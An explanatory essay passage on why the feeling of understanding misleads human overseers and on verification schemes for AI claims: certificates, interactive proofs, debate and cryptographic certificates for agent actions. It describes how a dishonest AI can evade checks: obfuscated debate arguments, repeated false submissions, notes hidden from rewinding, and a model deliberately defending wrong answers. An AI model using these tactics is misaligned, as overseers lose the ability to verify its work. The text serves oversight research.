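In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, the philosopher J. D. Trout (2002) argues that people should stop treating the feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct. Trout cites Ptolemy, who was sure that the earth lay at the centre of the universe and thought the pattern of longer and shorter days would make no sense otherwise. Another example is Galen, who explained melancholy by an excess of black bile. Both presumably felt much as Darwin did when he called natural selection's account of species "so satisfactory". Trout grants that the feeling sometimes accompanies true explanations, but famous examples cannot show how often, because nobody has counted the ordinary cases.

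Trout therefore turns to psychology, starting with *hindsight bias*, people's tendency to think they saw an outcome coming. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trip, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They tended to remember their estimates as more accurate than they had been, and 84% of those asked after three to six months showed the bias. People usually know the outcome already when they receive an explanation, so the outcome may seem to follow from the explanation more naturally than it would have beforehand.

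Trout suggests a way to demonstrate this. Someone tells a colleague that psychologists have found people more likely to help a stranger when many others are present. The colleague will probably say that this is obvious and offer a reason. The colleague is then told that the experiments found the opposite.

The second bias is overconfidence. In a 1977 study, Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to choose the more frequent of two causes of death and to state the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99% of the time but were right only 73% of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time. Trout adds that physicists, economists and demographers are overconfident even about their own subjects.

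Trout's claim that the feeling of understanding isn't even positively correlated with good explanation is stronger than these figures support. People who gave longer odds were right more often, so their confidence was some guide to accuracy, though a much weaker one than they thought. The study also concerned facts rather than explanations. Trout sees no reason why explanations should be different, which is a sensible guess but needs its own evidence.

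Trout makes a stronger case that people can know something without the feeling of understanding. In experiments on memory for voices, people listened to several speakers say words. They later recognized words faster and more accurately in those speakers' voices than in new ones, so they had learned the voices without noticing. Trout also warns that relying on the feeling can make people reluctant to accept true claims they don't understand. An overseer who rejected Cole's two factors because they don't explain why the number is composite would make this mistake.

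Trout judges explanations by their accuracy and by whether they lead to increasingly accurate theories, rather than by the feeling of understanding they give. That standard suits a scientific community with decades to test its ideas, but it is less useful to someone who has to make a decision the same day.

### Nguyen's argument

C. Thi Nguyen, another philosopher, starts from the position of the person with a decision to make. Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, argues that the feeling is risky because people have good reason to use it. The argument runs as follows:

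1. Nobody has time to investigate everything fully, so people need a quick way to decide when they have thought enough.
2. One signal they use is the feeling of clarity. They treat confusion as a reason to keep going and clarity as a reason to stop.
3. The feeling can occur without real understanding. If people had to confirm that they fully understood something before they could feel clear about it, the feeling would save them no work.
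4. Anyone who can produce the feeling without the understanding can therefore end an inquiry before its flaws come to light.
5. It is possible to produce the feeling on purpose. When people come to understand something, loose facts suddenly fit together. Afterwards they can easily classify new cases, explain them and pass the explanation on. A designer can build a system of ideas that provides these experiences.
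6. The designer has an advantage over an honest explainer, who has to fit the facts. The imitation also needs to last only until the reader stops looking.

Nguyen calls the second step a supposition, and says that the argument makes it plausible but that it needs more empirical work.

Nguyen's first example is the conspiracy theory. A believer can explain almost any event as the work of the same hidden enemy, and can dismiss critics as its agents. Each objection gives the believer another chance to explain something without effort. A flat-earth filmmaker told CNN that the universe had become "more manageable".

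The second example, which involves no deceiver, comes from a university where Nguyen once worked. Teachers entered test scores into a database that linked the scores to outcomes such as "Critical Thinking". The outcomes for each class fed into those for the department, and so on up to the university's core values. A teacher could see exactly how everything connected and could justify a course in terms that administrators would accept at once, whether or not the students had become better at thinking.

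Elgin's useful falsehoods also make things feel clear. Nguyen distinguishes them from these cases by arguing that scientists choose their false models in order to get the world right overall. That difference is real, but a reader who sees only the finished explanation may be unable to tell why someone chose the model.

One reply to Nguyen is that the feeling is usually reliable in familiar fields. Psychologists have studied a simple part of it called *fluency*, which is how easily a person takes in information. People are more likely to believe a statement if they have come across it before or if it is printed in a clearer typeface. Nguyen cites a mathematical analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who found that fluency is a good guide to truth when people encounter more true statements than false ones, and a better one as the proportion of true statements rises.

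How reliably a feeling of clarity indicates a correct explanation depends on how many explanations are correct and how many incorrect ones also feel clear. Suppose an overseer reads 100 explanations, of which 90 are correct, and that 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the incorrect ones feel clear. Then 76 feel clear, and 72 of those (95%) are correct. If only half of the 100 were correct, the figure would be 67%. If 90 were correct but someone had polished the ten incorrect ones until they all felt clear, 82 would feel clear, and 72 of those (88%) would be correct. This is slightly worse than the 90% the overseer would get by accepting every explanation without reading it.

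So the reply works only while correct explanations feel clear more often than incorrect ones. Deliberately polishing explanations can remove that difference, and so can any process that selects the explanations readers like. The overseer might not notice, because most of the explanations they accept would still be correct.

Feedback offers some protection, since, as Nguyen accepts, people can change their habits when they find out they were wrong. Engineers discover the flaws in a theory of bridges when the bridges fall down, but errors about morals or complicated social questions are seldom so obvious. A person can therefore become familiar with a field over many years without ever learning which of their judgments were mistaken.

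Trout gives the example of admissions and hiring officers who hold unstructured interviews. They predict people's performance less well than simple statistical rules that ignore the interviews. They may have long experience, but they don't find out how the people they rejected would have done. Trout also mentions an experiment in which carefully prepared feedback eliminated overconfidence, but notes that scientists don't get that kind of training in their ordinary work.

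Nguyen's remedy is to become suspicious of ideas that go down "just a little too sweetly", as people have learned to be wary of snacks engineered to be irresistible. This suspicion makes more sense as a reason to check an explanation than as a reason to reject it, since the pairing proof of the sum formula is very satisfying and also correct. If an explanation feels complete and a mistake would be serious, the overseer should make one more check.

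### What happens when people try to explain

The most direct evidence of a gap between how well people feel they understand something and how well they do when tested comes from a procedure that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes the procedure in detail. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They used it to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote out, step by step, how one part's action leads to the next. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

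People rated their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Other researchers have found it in children and in experts. The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. This makes sense, because people notice immediately when they can't name a capital, but they can use a zipper every day without ever needing to know how it works.

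Part of the illusion of understanding may come from answering an easier question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. Someone who picks up a wireless speaker and asks "How does this work?" usually wants instructions for connecting a phone, not an explanation of radio waves. An overseer could similarly mistake knowing which button in a computer program produces the monthly report for knowing how the program calculates the figures.

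Rozenblit and Keil suggest, in a passage quoted by the blog Skeptophilia, that the illusion may be useful because it stops people from searching for ever deeper explanations. Nguyen gives clarity a similar role. Rozenblit and Keil also report in that passage that warning participants beforehand reduced the fall in their ratings but did not eliminate it.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered studies in which people who tried to explain one thing also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. After explaining how a zipper works, for example, they said they knew less about how snow forms. Explaining a zipper can't have revealed gaps in their knowledge of snow, so at least part of the fall must be a general loss of confidence. This casts doubt on the usual account of why ratings fall, which is that people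 discover particular gaps in their knowledge when they try to explain. The exercise may make an overseer more modest, but it doesn't reliably show which of their beliefs are shallow.

The procedure also relies mainly on people's ratings of themselves, both before and after. *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty* reports an international survey that compared such ratings with a simple test. Over 70% of participants initially said that they could explain climate change. They then had to pick the most widely accepted definition from three options, and the most widely accepted explanation from another three. About 41% identified both correctly. Guessing would have produced about 11%, so many participants did know something. But far more had said they could explain climate change, which is harder than recognizing an explanation in a list.

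This happens to scientists too, and they sometimes take precautions. Shiffrin and colleagues note that equations for airflow have long existed, and that some experts say they explain how wings work. Aircraft manufacturers still test new designs in wind tunnels before building them.

### Explanations with irrelevant neuroscience

Another group of experiments tested whether added material can make a bad explanation more satisfying. Deena Weisberg and colleagues published the first in 2008. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design and two attempts to repeat it.

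Weisberg's team wrote descriptions of 18 findings from psychology. One was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. Each explanation also came in a version that mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe. The brain information added nothing, because it only restated the described finding in terms of the brain.

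The participants were 81 people with no training in the subject, 22 students in a neuroscience course, and 48 experts. They rated how satisfying the explanations were on a scale from −3 to 3. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among the untrained participants and the students, but not among the experts. Experts found good explanations less satisfying when they contained neuroscience.

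For some years the result looked doubtful. In 2014, Scurich and Shniderman wrote in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* that attempts to repeat this finding and a related one about pictures of brains had mostly failed. In their own two experiments, people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. They thought the study was sound if its result agreed with what they already believed, and criticized the identical study if it did not. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* cites two reviews and several other studies that failed to reproduce the finding about pictures.

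The evidence for the effect of words is stronger. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a small but clear effect among laypeople. Other studies have shown that the added length does not fully explain the effect. A similar effect appears in other sciences when an explanation includes irrelevant details from a more basic science, so it may not be specific to neuroscience.

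Väth and colleagues' results are mixed. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 German students each rated one version of the explanation of the curse of knowledge, on a scale from −2 to 2. The plain good explanation scored 0.83, and adding neuroscience lowered it to 0.28. The bad explanation scored about zero with or without neuroscience. In an online experiment with all 18 findings, 430 people gave 1,624 ratings, and adding neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise. Which finding people read about affected the ratings about as much as the quality of the explanation did. A result from a single example, including the classroom result, is therefore weak evidence about explanations in general.

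The small difference between good and bad explanations is more worrying than the neuroscience. In the online experiment, good explanations averaged 0.89 on a seven-point scale and bad ones averaged 0.20. The bad explanations explained nothing, yet on average people were mildly satisfied with them. Even some researchers with years of experience gave them two or three points. A writer could exploit other preferences too. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that people like longer explanations and explanations that give the phenomenon an empty label.

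An overseer who rates AI explanations by how satisfying they are would use much the same measure. But these participants could not check anything and lost nothing by being wrong. Experiments in which people use AI advice to make decisions are better evidence of how often overseers accept wrong answers.

### Illusions of understanding in science done with AI

In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett applied these ideas to scientific research in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. Scientists hope that AI will read the literature for them, stand in for human participants, analyse data too large for people to handle, and judge papers. Messeri and Crockett argue that these uses are tempting because they promise to overcome human limits such as bias and lack of time, and that the same promise makes scientists likely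 to trust the tools too much.

Messeri and Crockett expect this to create three illusions, which they fear could leave scientists producing more research but understanding less. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon better than they do because an AI system predicts it well. They may believe they are exploring every worthwhile hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit AI tools. And they may regard the tools as objective, although particular people supplied the data and made the choices behind the tools.

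This argument is about what is likely to happen, and it draws on earlier psychology research, including experiments in which people who had looked up explanations online became more confident that they could explain unrelated things. Shiffrin and colleagues also think it plausible that people mistake information they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system for their own knowledge.

The claim about a narrower range of hypotheses has since received some support from a 2026 *Nature* study, in which Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues analyzed 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI use was associated with a range of topics about 5% smaller. The study can't fully separate cause from effect, because scientists may have already been working on data-rich topics when they adopted AI. Many of the papers also predate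 chatbots.

Counting topics cannot show what any scientist understood. To test the first illusion, researchers would have to ask scientists what they think they understand after working with an AI system, and compare the answers with what they can do without it. Using a model that predicts well isn't enough to show that someone has the illusion. Shiffrin and colleagues describe designers whose models of aircraft wings work well, but who admit that they cannot fully explain them. People who use a model this way and keep checking it against wind tunnels don't have the illusion.

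### Knowing where an explanation stops

The designers are safe because they know what their models are good for. Similarly, a lossy explanation can be acceptable, provided the reader knows which questions it can answer. A teacher can explain that the ideal gas law works well for gases at around atmospheric pressure and far from condensing, but that it can't be used to predict condensation or how a smell spreads. A student who knows this can use the law's false picture of molecules without being misled.

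General disclaimers don't meet the condition. "This is a simplification" is true of nearly every explanation, and it may make the writer seem more candid without helping the reader avoid mistakes. A useful limit is specific enough that someone can test a case on each side of it. Adding "for fair dice" to Newton's sentence about the sixes would have warned a reader with loaded dice.

Newton didn't state that limit, and apparently didn't know the sentence needed one. Honesty is therefore not enough, because explainers can pass on only the limits they know. Someone has to find the limits, either by calculating how far the simplified account departs from the full one or by giving readers new cases and seeing where they go wrong.

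## What a certificate guarantees when a person does the checking

Readers could not tell from Newton's explanation of the dice problem where it stopped working. A certificate comes with a fixed procedure for checking the claim, and mathematicians can often calculate how likely that procedure is to accept a false claim. The calculation usually assumes that nobody makes a mistake in following the procedure, which is reasonable when a computer does the checking but less so when a tired overseer does it by hand.

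### Evidence that anyone can check

If someone asks whether any of the numbers 15, 22, 37, 41, 58 and 64 add up to exactly 100, the answer is yes, and the certificate is 22, 37 and 41. Computer scientists use *NP* to mean the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that is short and quick to check, even if it is very hard to find.

A "no" answer can be harder to support. No combination of the same numbers adds up to 102, but a doubter may have to try all 63 combinations to be sure. With 60 numbers there would be more than a billion billion combinations, and nobody knows of a type of short certificate that works for every such case.

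For some problems, a program can supply a certificate with either answer. A program that does this is called a *certifying algorithm*. For example, a program might decide whether dinner guests can sit at two tables with no enemies at the same table. If they can, it outputs a seating plan. If they can't, it outputs a ring of an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. The tables must alternate around the ring to separate neighbours, but because the number is odd, the last guest ends up at the same table as the first, who is an enemy.

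The ring explains why no seating plan works, while a seating plan shows only that a working plan exists. Either check works even if the program is full of bugs, because the overseer checks the answer and not the program.

### Proofs by questioning

Some true claims have no known short certificate, but a prover can still support them by answering unpredictable questions. For example, a person who can't tell red from green holds two balls that are otherwise identical, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The first person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend then says whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the friend can answer correctly every time. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row.

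This is an *interactive proof*, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. It is complete because an honest friend always passes, and sound because no strategy lets a dishonest one do better than guessing. The soundness depends on the coin, because a friend who could predict the swaps would pass even if both balls were red.

The ten answers don't reveal which ball is red, or anything else except that the colours differ. Such proofs are called *zero-knowledge* proofs. Formally, a proof is zero-knowledge if the doubter could have produced the same record of the conversation without the friend. Here the doubter could have written down the right answers alone, because they knew each time whether they had swapped the balls. For the same reason, the record won't convince anyone else. An overseer who reads a transcript of someone else's questions has to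 trust the person who chose them.

Zero-knowledge proofs are the extreme case of checking without understanding, because the person checking becomes almost certain that the claim is true but learns nothing else.

### An overseer who makes mistakes

The classical theory treats the checker as an algorithm that never makes mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces that algorithm with a person who has limited time and attention, reviewing a language model's claim. In the paper's main example, a model has written a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, one comparison is enough to reject the claim, but it is harder to say how many comparisons that find no conflict would be enough to accept it.

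Their protocol works as follows:

1. The overseer fixes the claim and the records it refers to, the number of rounds they can manage, and δ, the highest chance of accepting a false claim that they will tolerate.
2. In each round the overseer chooses a check, at least partly at random, and asks the model for the material it requires.
3. If the check fails, the overseer rejects the claim.
4. If it passes, the overseer multiplies a running score by 1/q̄, where q̄ is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes that check. The score starts at 1.
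5. The overseer accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if the rounds run out first.

The overseer can also ask for clarification, which uses up a round but leaves the score unchanged.

The limit q̄ combines two numbers. One is q, the highest chance that a false claim would pass if the overseer carried out the check correctly. The other is c, the lowest chance that the overseer does carry it out correctly. In the worst case a bungled check always passes, so

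q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The first theorem guarantees that if a claim is false, the overseer's chance of ever accepting it is at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. Each round multiplies a false claim's score by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise reduces it to zero, so on average the score doesn't grow. The proof treats the score like a gambler's money. A gambler who starts with £1 and never plays a game with favourable odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, and for the same reason a false claim has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20.

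The second theorem concerns true claims. An honest model may cite the wrong record, and the overseer may misread the right one. If the model answers adequately with probability at least a in each round, and the score needs n passes to reach its target, the overseer accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. Neither theorem assumes that the rounds are independent, but the probability limits for each round must hold whatever happened in earlier rounds.

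### Why some checks are worth more than others

Random checks work badly on a short schedule. Suppose a schedule has to meet 20 requirements and violates one. Checking a requirement at random finds the fault with probability 1/20, so even an overseer who makes no mistakes needs 59 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. The same overseer would be certain to find the fault by checking all 20 requirements once, which takes about a third of the effort.

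The overseer's mistakes make the comparison worse. If the overseer errs on 2% of checks, a correct schedule is guaranteed only about a 30% chance of passing 59 checks, compared with 67% for 20. A sensible organizer would recheck an apparent conflict before rejecting the schedule, but the protocol has no such step.

Longer lists need even more random checks. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a schedule with 100 requirements needs 332 passes when the overseer carries out 90% of checks correctly. They also let the overseer follow up suspicious entries, as long as a fixed share of the checks stays random and the model can't identify which ones. If only a fifth of the checks are random, the number of passes rises to 1,663, because the calculation counts only the random ones.

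To multiply two matrices, or tables of numbers, one combines each row of the first with each column of the second. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to test whether a matrix C is the product of matrices A and B. The checker picks a random list t of zeros and ones, multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times t.

For example, take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a model gives the last entry as 51. There are four possible lists:

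| t | A times (B times t) | C times t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

Two of the four lists expose the error. For any matrix with a wrong entry, at least half of the possible lists do, because changing the digit of t that corresponds to the wrong entry's column also changes the discrepancy in that entry's row. The discrepancy therefore can't be zero both before and after the change.

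Each check therefore lets an error through at most half the time, and five checks leave a chance of about 3%. If the overseer errs on 2% of checks, q̄ is 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. The guarantees then depend on the number of checks, assuming that an honest model always answers adequately:

| Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 94.1% |
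| 4 | 6.8% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 81.7% |

An overseer who wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones must use exactly five checks. Each additional check makes both false and true claims less likely to pass. If the overseer's total time is fixed, it also leaves less time for each check, so the overseer is likely to make more mistakes.

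The two examples differ in how many of the possible checks would reveal a single error. A conflict in the schedule shows up in only one of the 20 possible checks, while one wrong entry in a matrix makes at least half of the possible checks fail, however large the matrix is. A good certificate makes any error easy to find. This matters more than the number of checks, and the certificate's designer can control it.

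Zhang and colleagues also compare five runs of Freivalds' check with multiplying two 20-by-20 matrices directly. They assume that direct multiplication is so demanding that a person gets it wrong about 6% of the time, which misses a 5% target for false acceptance. The five runs meet the target, at 3.3%. But if direct multiplication were half as demanding as they assume, it would also meet the target, and it would accept more true claims than the five runs.

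Nobody has measured these error rates. Measuring the average rates for a group of volunteers wouldn't be enough, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because the limit c has to hold even against a model that answers accurately but arranges its answers to be hard to check. The guarantee also covers only one fixed claim. If a model could submit 14 wrong schedules one after another, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, it would have about an even chance of getting at least one accepted.

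### Simulations without people

The simulations in the paper used a second language model in place of the person. One model answered a question and offered supporting claims, and the other accepted the answer, rejected it or challenged part of it. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the second model accepted the first model's initial answer without any change to it. They used 198 difficult science questions from a test called GPQA Diamond and 513 from Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder:

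| Answering model / checking model | Test | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
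| GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

In another test on GPQA Diamond, Sonnet deliberately defended wrong answers, and Haiku accepted 6% of them. When the instructions also told Sonnet that it was facing a smaller model, Haiku accepted 9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

None of this tests the theorems, because the checking models chose their own questions and kept no score. But it does show how much the outcome of a conversation can vary when no checks are prescribed. Haiku was a useful filter on the easier test, but on the harder one it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. A human overseer could easily check claims in the same selective way.

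### Claims too long for one person

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* for very long claims. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges. Each debater looks for the weakest point in the other's case, so the dispute narrows until the person can settle it directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two systems argue about a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the system defending the change traces the function step by step. The critic then disputes a single call to a software library, and the defender cites the library's documentation. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up.

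In theory, the judge has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of debate in which one debater writes out the result of every step in a computation and the other points to one step that is wrong. If the computation has about a million steps, each with a yes-or-no result, the judge reads 23 bits. Twenty of them identify the disputed step, and the other three are its result and its two inputs.

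However, the second debater has to find the wrong step, and this analysis assumes debaters of unlimited ability. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when they tried debate with people, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is composite, but nobody has published its factors. To argue that it is prime, a dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but being able to tell which one for any X would amount to knowing the factors. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the ranges into smaller ones, nearly all of which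 contain no factor.

A judge might learn to distrust this trick, but Barnes and Christiano found that debaters could do something similar with every physics question they studied. The debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and that their answer follows from it, then support the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, they either are defending something true or have collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

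Honest debaters suffer as well, because an opponent can claim that any long, correct argument must contain a mistake somewhere. If the judge picks a step at random, it will be correct in the honest argument and almost certainly correct in the dishonest one, which is the problem of the 20 requirements on a much larger scale. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if random checks would expose any flaw that makes it fail, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make it fail.

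An AI system could avoid the problem by writing out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full argument can be far too long for the system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning was short.

### Betting on where the flaw is

In *prover-estimator debate*, a protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the prover splits a claim into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true, but doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover gains or loses points according to the size of the estimator's error and whether the prover got its direction right, and the stakes rise as the debate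 goes on.

To see why this discourages obfuscation, suppose that one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten that the claim is true and loses 0.9 the one time it is false. On average, the prover gains nothing from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

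The theorem behind this holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's strategy has to suit the particular prover. The estimator also needs more computation than the prover, and the bound on how much it needs includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is now the number of smaller claims at each step. With ten claims the factor is about a billion, so each step can be split into only a few claims.

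An honest prover also needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small errors in the evidence. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. A long proof in which every step must hold is much less stable, so an honest prover may lose even with a correct proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this in exchange for safety, because the protocol can't distinguish such proofs from obfuscated ones. Their first definition of stability made their main theorem wrong. The current version, dated July 2026, corrects the error, which three of its coauthors found.

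All three later helped to design a simpler protocol, described in Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. If the opponent shows that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that claim.

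Suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when in fact most do not. Then at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, and checking one of the 66 at random finds such a paper about a quarter of the time. If the prover claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false one could be enough to reverse the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it.

When the argument has several levels, these chances multiply. If each claim splits into 99 others at each of five levels, and the chance of finding a lie is one in four at each level, one run of the debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/1,024. About 3,100 runs bring the chance of missing it below 5%. That requires many human judgments, but far fewer than checking all of the roughly 9.5 billion claims at the lowest level. Unlike the earlier protocol's guarantee, this one applies to each individual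 question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better without further assumptions about how human judgments relate to one another.

### Doing without an opponent

Debate works only if the debaters are about equally capable and one of them argues for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) suggest this may be unrealistic, so they return to interactive proofs with a single untrusted prover. No efficient proof of this kind can cover every computation that relies on human judgments. If any one of a million judgments could change the result, the checker would have to examine them all.

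They therefore assume that the computation is *robust*, meaning that a small share of wrong judgments doesn't change its result. The prover commits to a list of all the questions and answers, then proves that they lead to the claimed result. The checker picks some of the answers at random and asks a person about them. If the result can survive errors in 5% of the answers, a false result requires more than 5% of them to be wrong, so 59 random checks are enough to find a wrong answer with 95% probability. That was more checking than a schedule with 20 requirements needed, but it is also enough for a computation that uses a billion judgments.

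Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer wouldn't mean much. They suggest making a task more robust by asking several people each question. That doesn't work for some tasks, including their own example of a legal contract, in which every passage has to be correct. With 100 passages and five people judging each, a prover who wants to hide one bad passage has to misreport only three of the 500 answers.

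Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for sources whose answers fit a polynomial of low degree. Changing one answer would then force changes almost everywhere, much as two different straight lines can cross only once. The checker therefore needs to verify only one random point. Software can convert any database into this form, but there is no obvious way to do this for human judgment.

An AI system's owner can save its state and restore it, which can't be done with a human prover. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to question a prover repeatedly from the same saved point. The prover can't fit its answers to the other questions because it has no memory of them. In the paper's experiment, a program that recognizes handwritten digits stood in for human judgment. The checker consulted this program about 76 times to verify computations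 that used it up to 67 million times. The guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the owner doesn't also restore, so it would not cover an agent with internet access.

### Certificates for what agents do

Some researchers want AI agents to supply a certificate before each important action. Gabbay (2026) notes in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* that a digital signature identifies who sent an instruction, and a log helps people reconstruct events afterwards, but neither can show in advance that an action complies with a policy.

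Gabbay's method turns the policy into arithmetic, with 0 standing for "true" and any positive number for "false". The condition x = y becomes (x − y)². To require two conditions, one adds their values, and to require either of them, one multiplies. A company might let an agent pay an invoice only if the amount matches the order and the approver is employee 1 or employee 2. This becomes

(amount − order)² + (approver − 1)² × (approver − 2)²

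If the invoice and the order are both for £500 and employee 2 approves, the total is 0. If the invoice is for £510 instead, the total is 100 and the payment breaks the policy. Cryptographic methods can then produce a short proof that the total is 0, without revealing the figures if necessary.

A certificate must include the evidence for a claim even when the claim is true. In one of Gabbay's examples, a table that correctly lists 2² = 4 fails the check because it leaves out 2¹ = 2, the step from which 2² = 4 should follow.

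*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) adds a permanent record to the checking process. Before anyone acts on an AI system's output, a separate program checks a formal proof that the output complies with published rules. The person or company responsible then makes an entry in a ledger whose entries nobody can alter. This commits them to the output, the proof, the version of the checking program and the time, but they reveal the proof only in an audit. Avni and colleagues built working examples for calculating tax, checking that a self-driving car follows its rules, and showing how a system arrived at a recommendation.

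When a computer does the arithmetic, the overseer's slips matter much less. The remaining risks lie in the cryptography and in what the certificate leaves out. Guan and colleagues, whose protocol needs no cryptography, warn that discoveries by AI systems are putting the usual cryptographic assumptions under pressure. Gabbay points out that a certificate doesn't show that the policy is right, and Avni and colleagues exclude both that question and whether the inputs are genuine. An agent could therefore obtain a valid certificate for paying a forged invoice if someone had also forged a matching order.

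## Explanations whose inaccuracy can be measured

An overseer can rarely tell how wrong a simplified explanation is, and a certificate often doesn't explain why its claim is true. Several research groups have tried to solve both problems by writing explanations in a form that a computer can check. The check produces a number, such as how many errors the data can contain without invalidating the explanation, or how much of a network's accuracy the explanation accounts for.

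### Training examples that force a prediction

In *Proofs as Explanations*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) explain a prediction by pointing to a few of the examples the AI system learned from. These examples must be chosen so that every rule of an agreed type that fits them gives the new case the same label.

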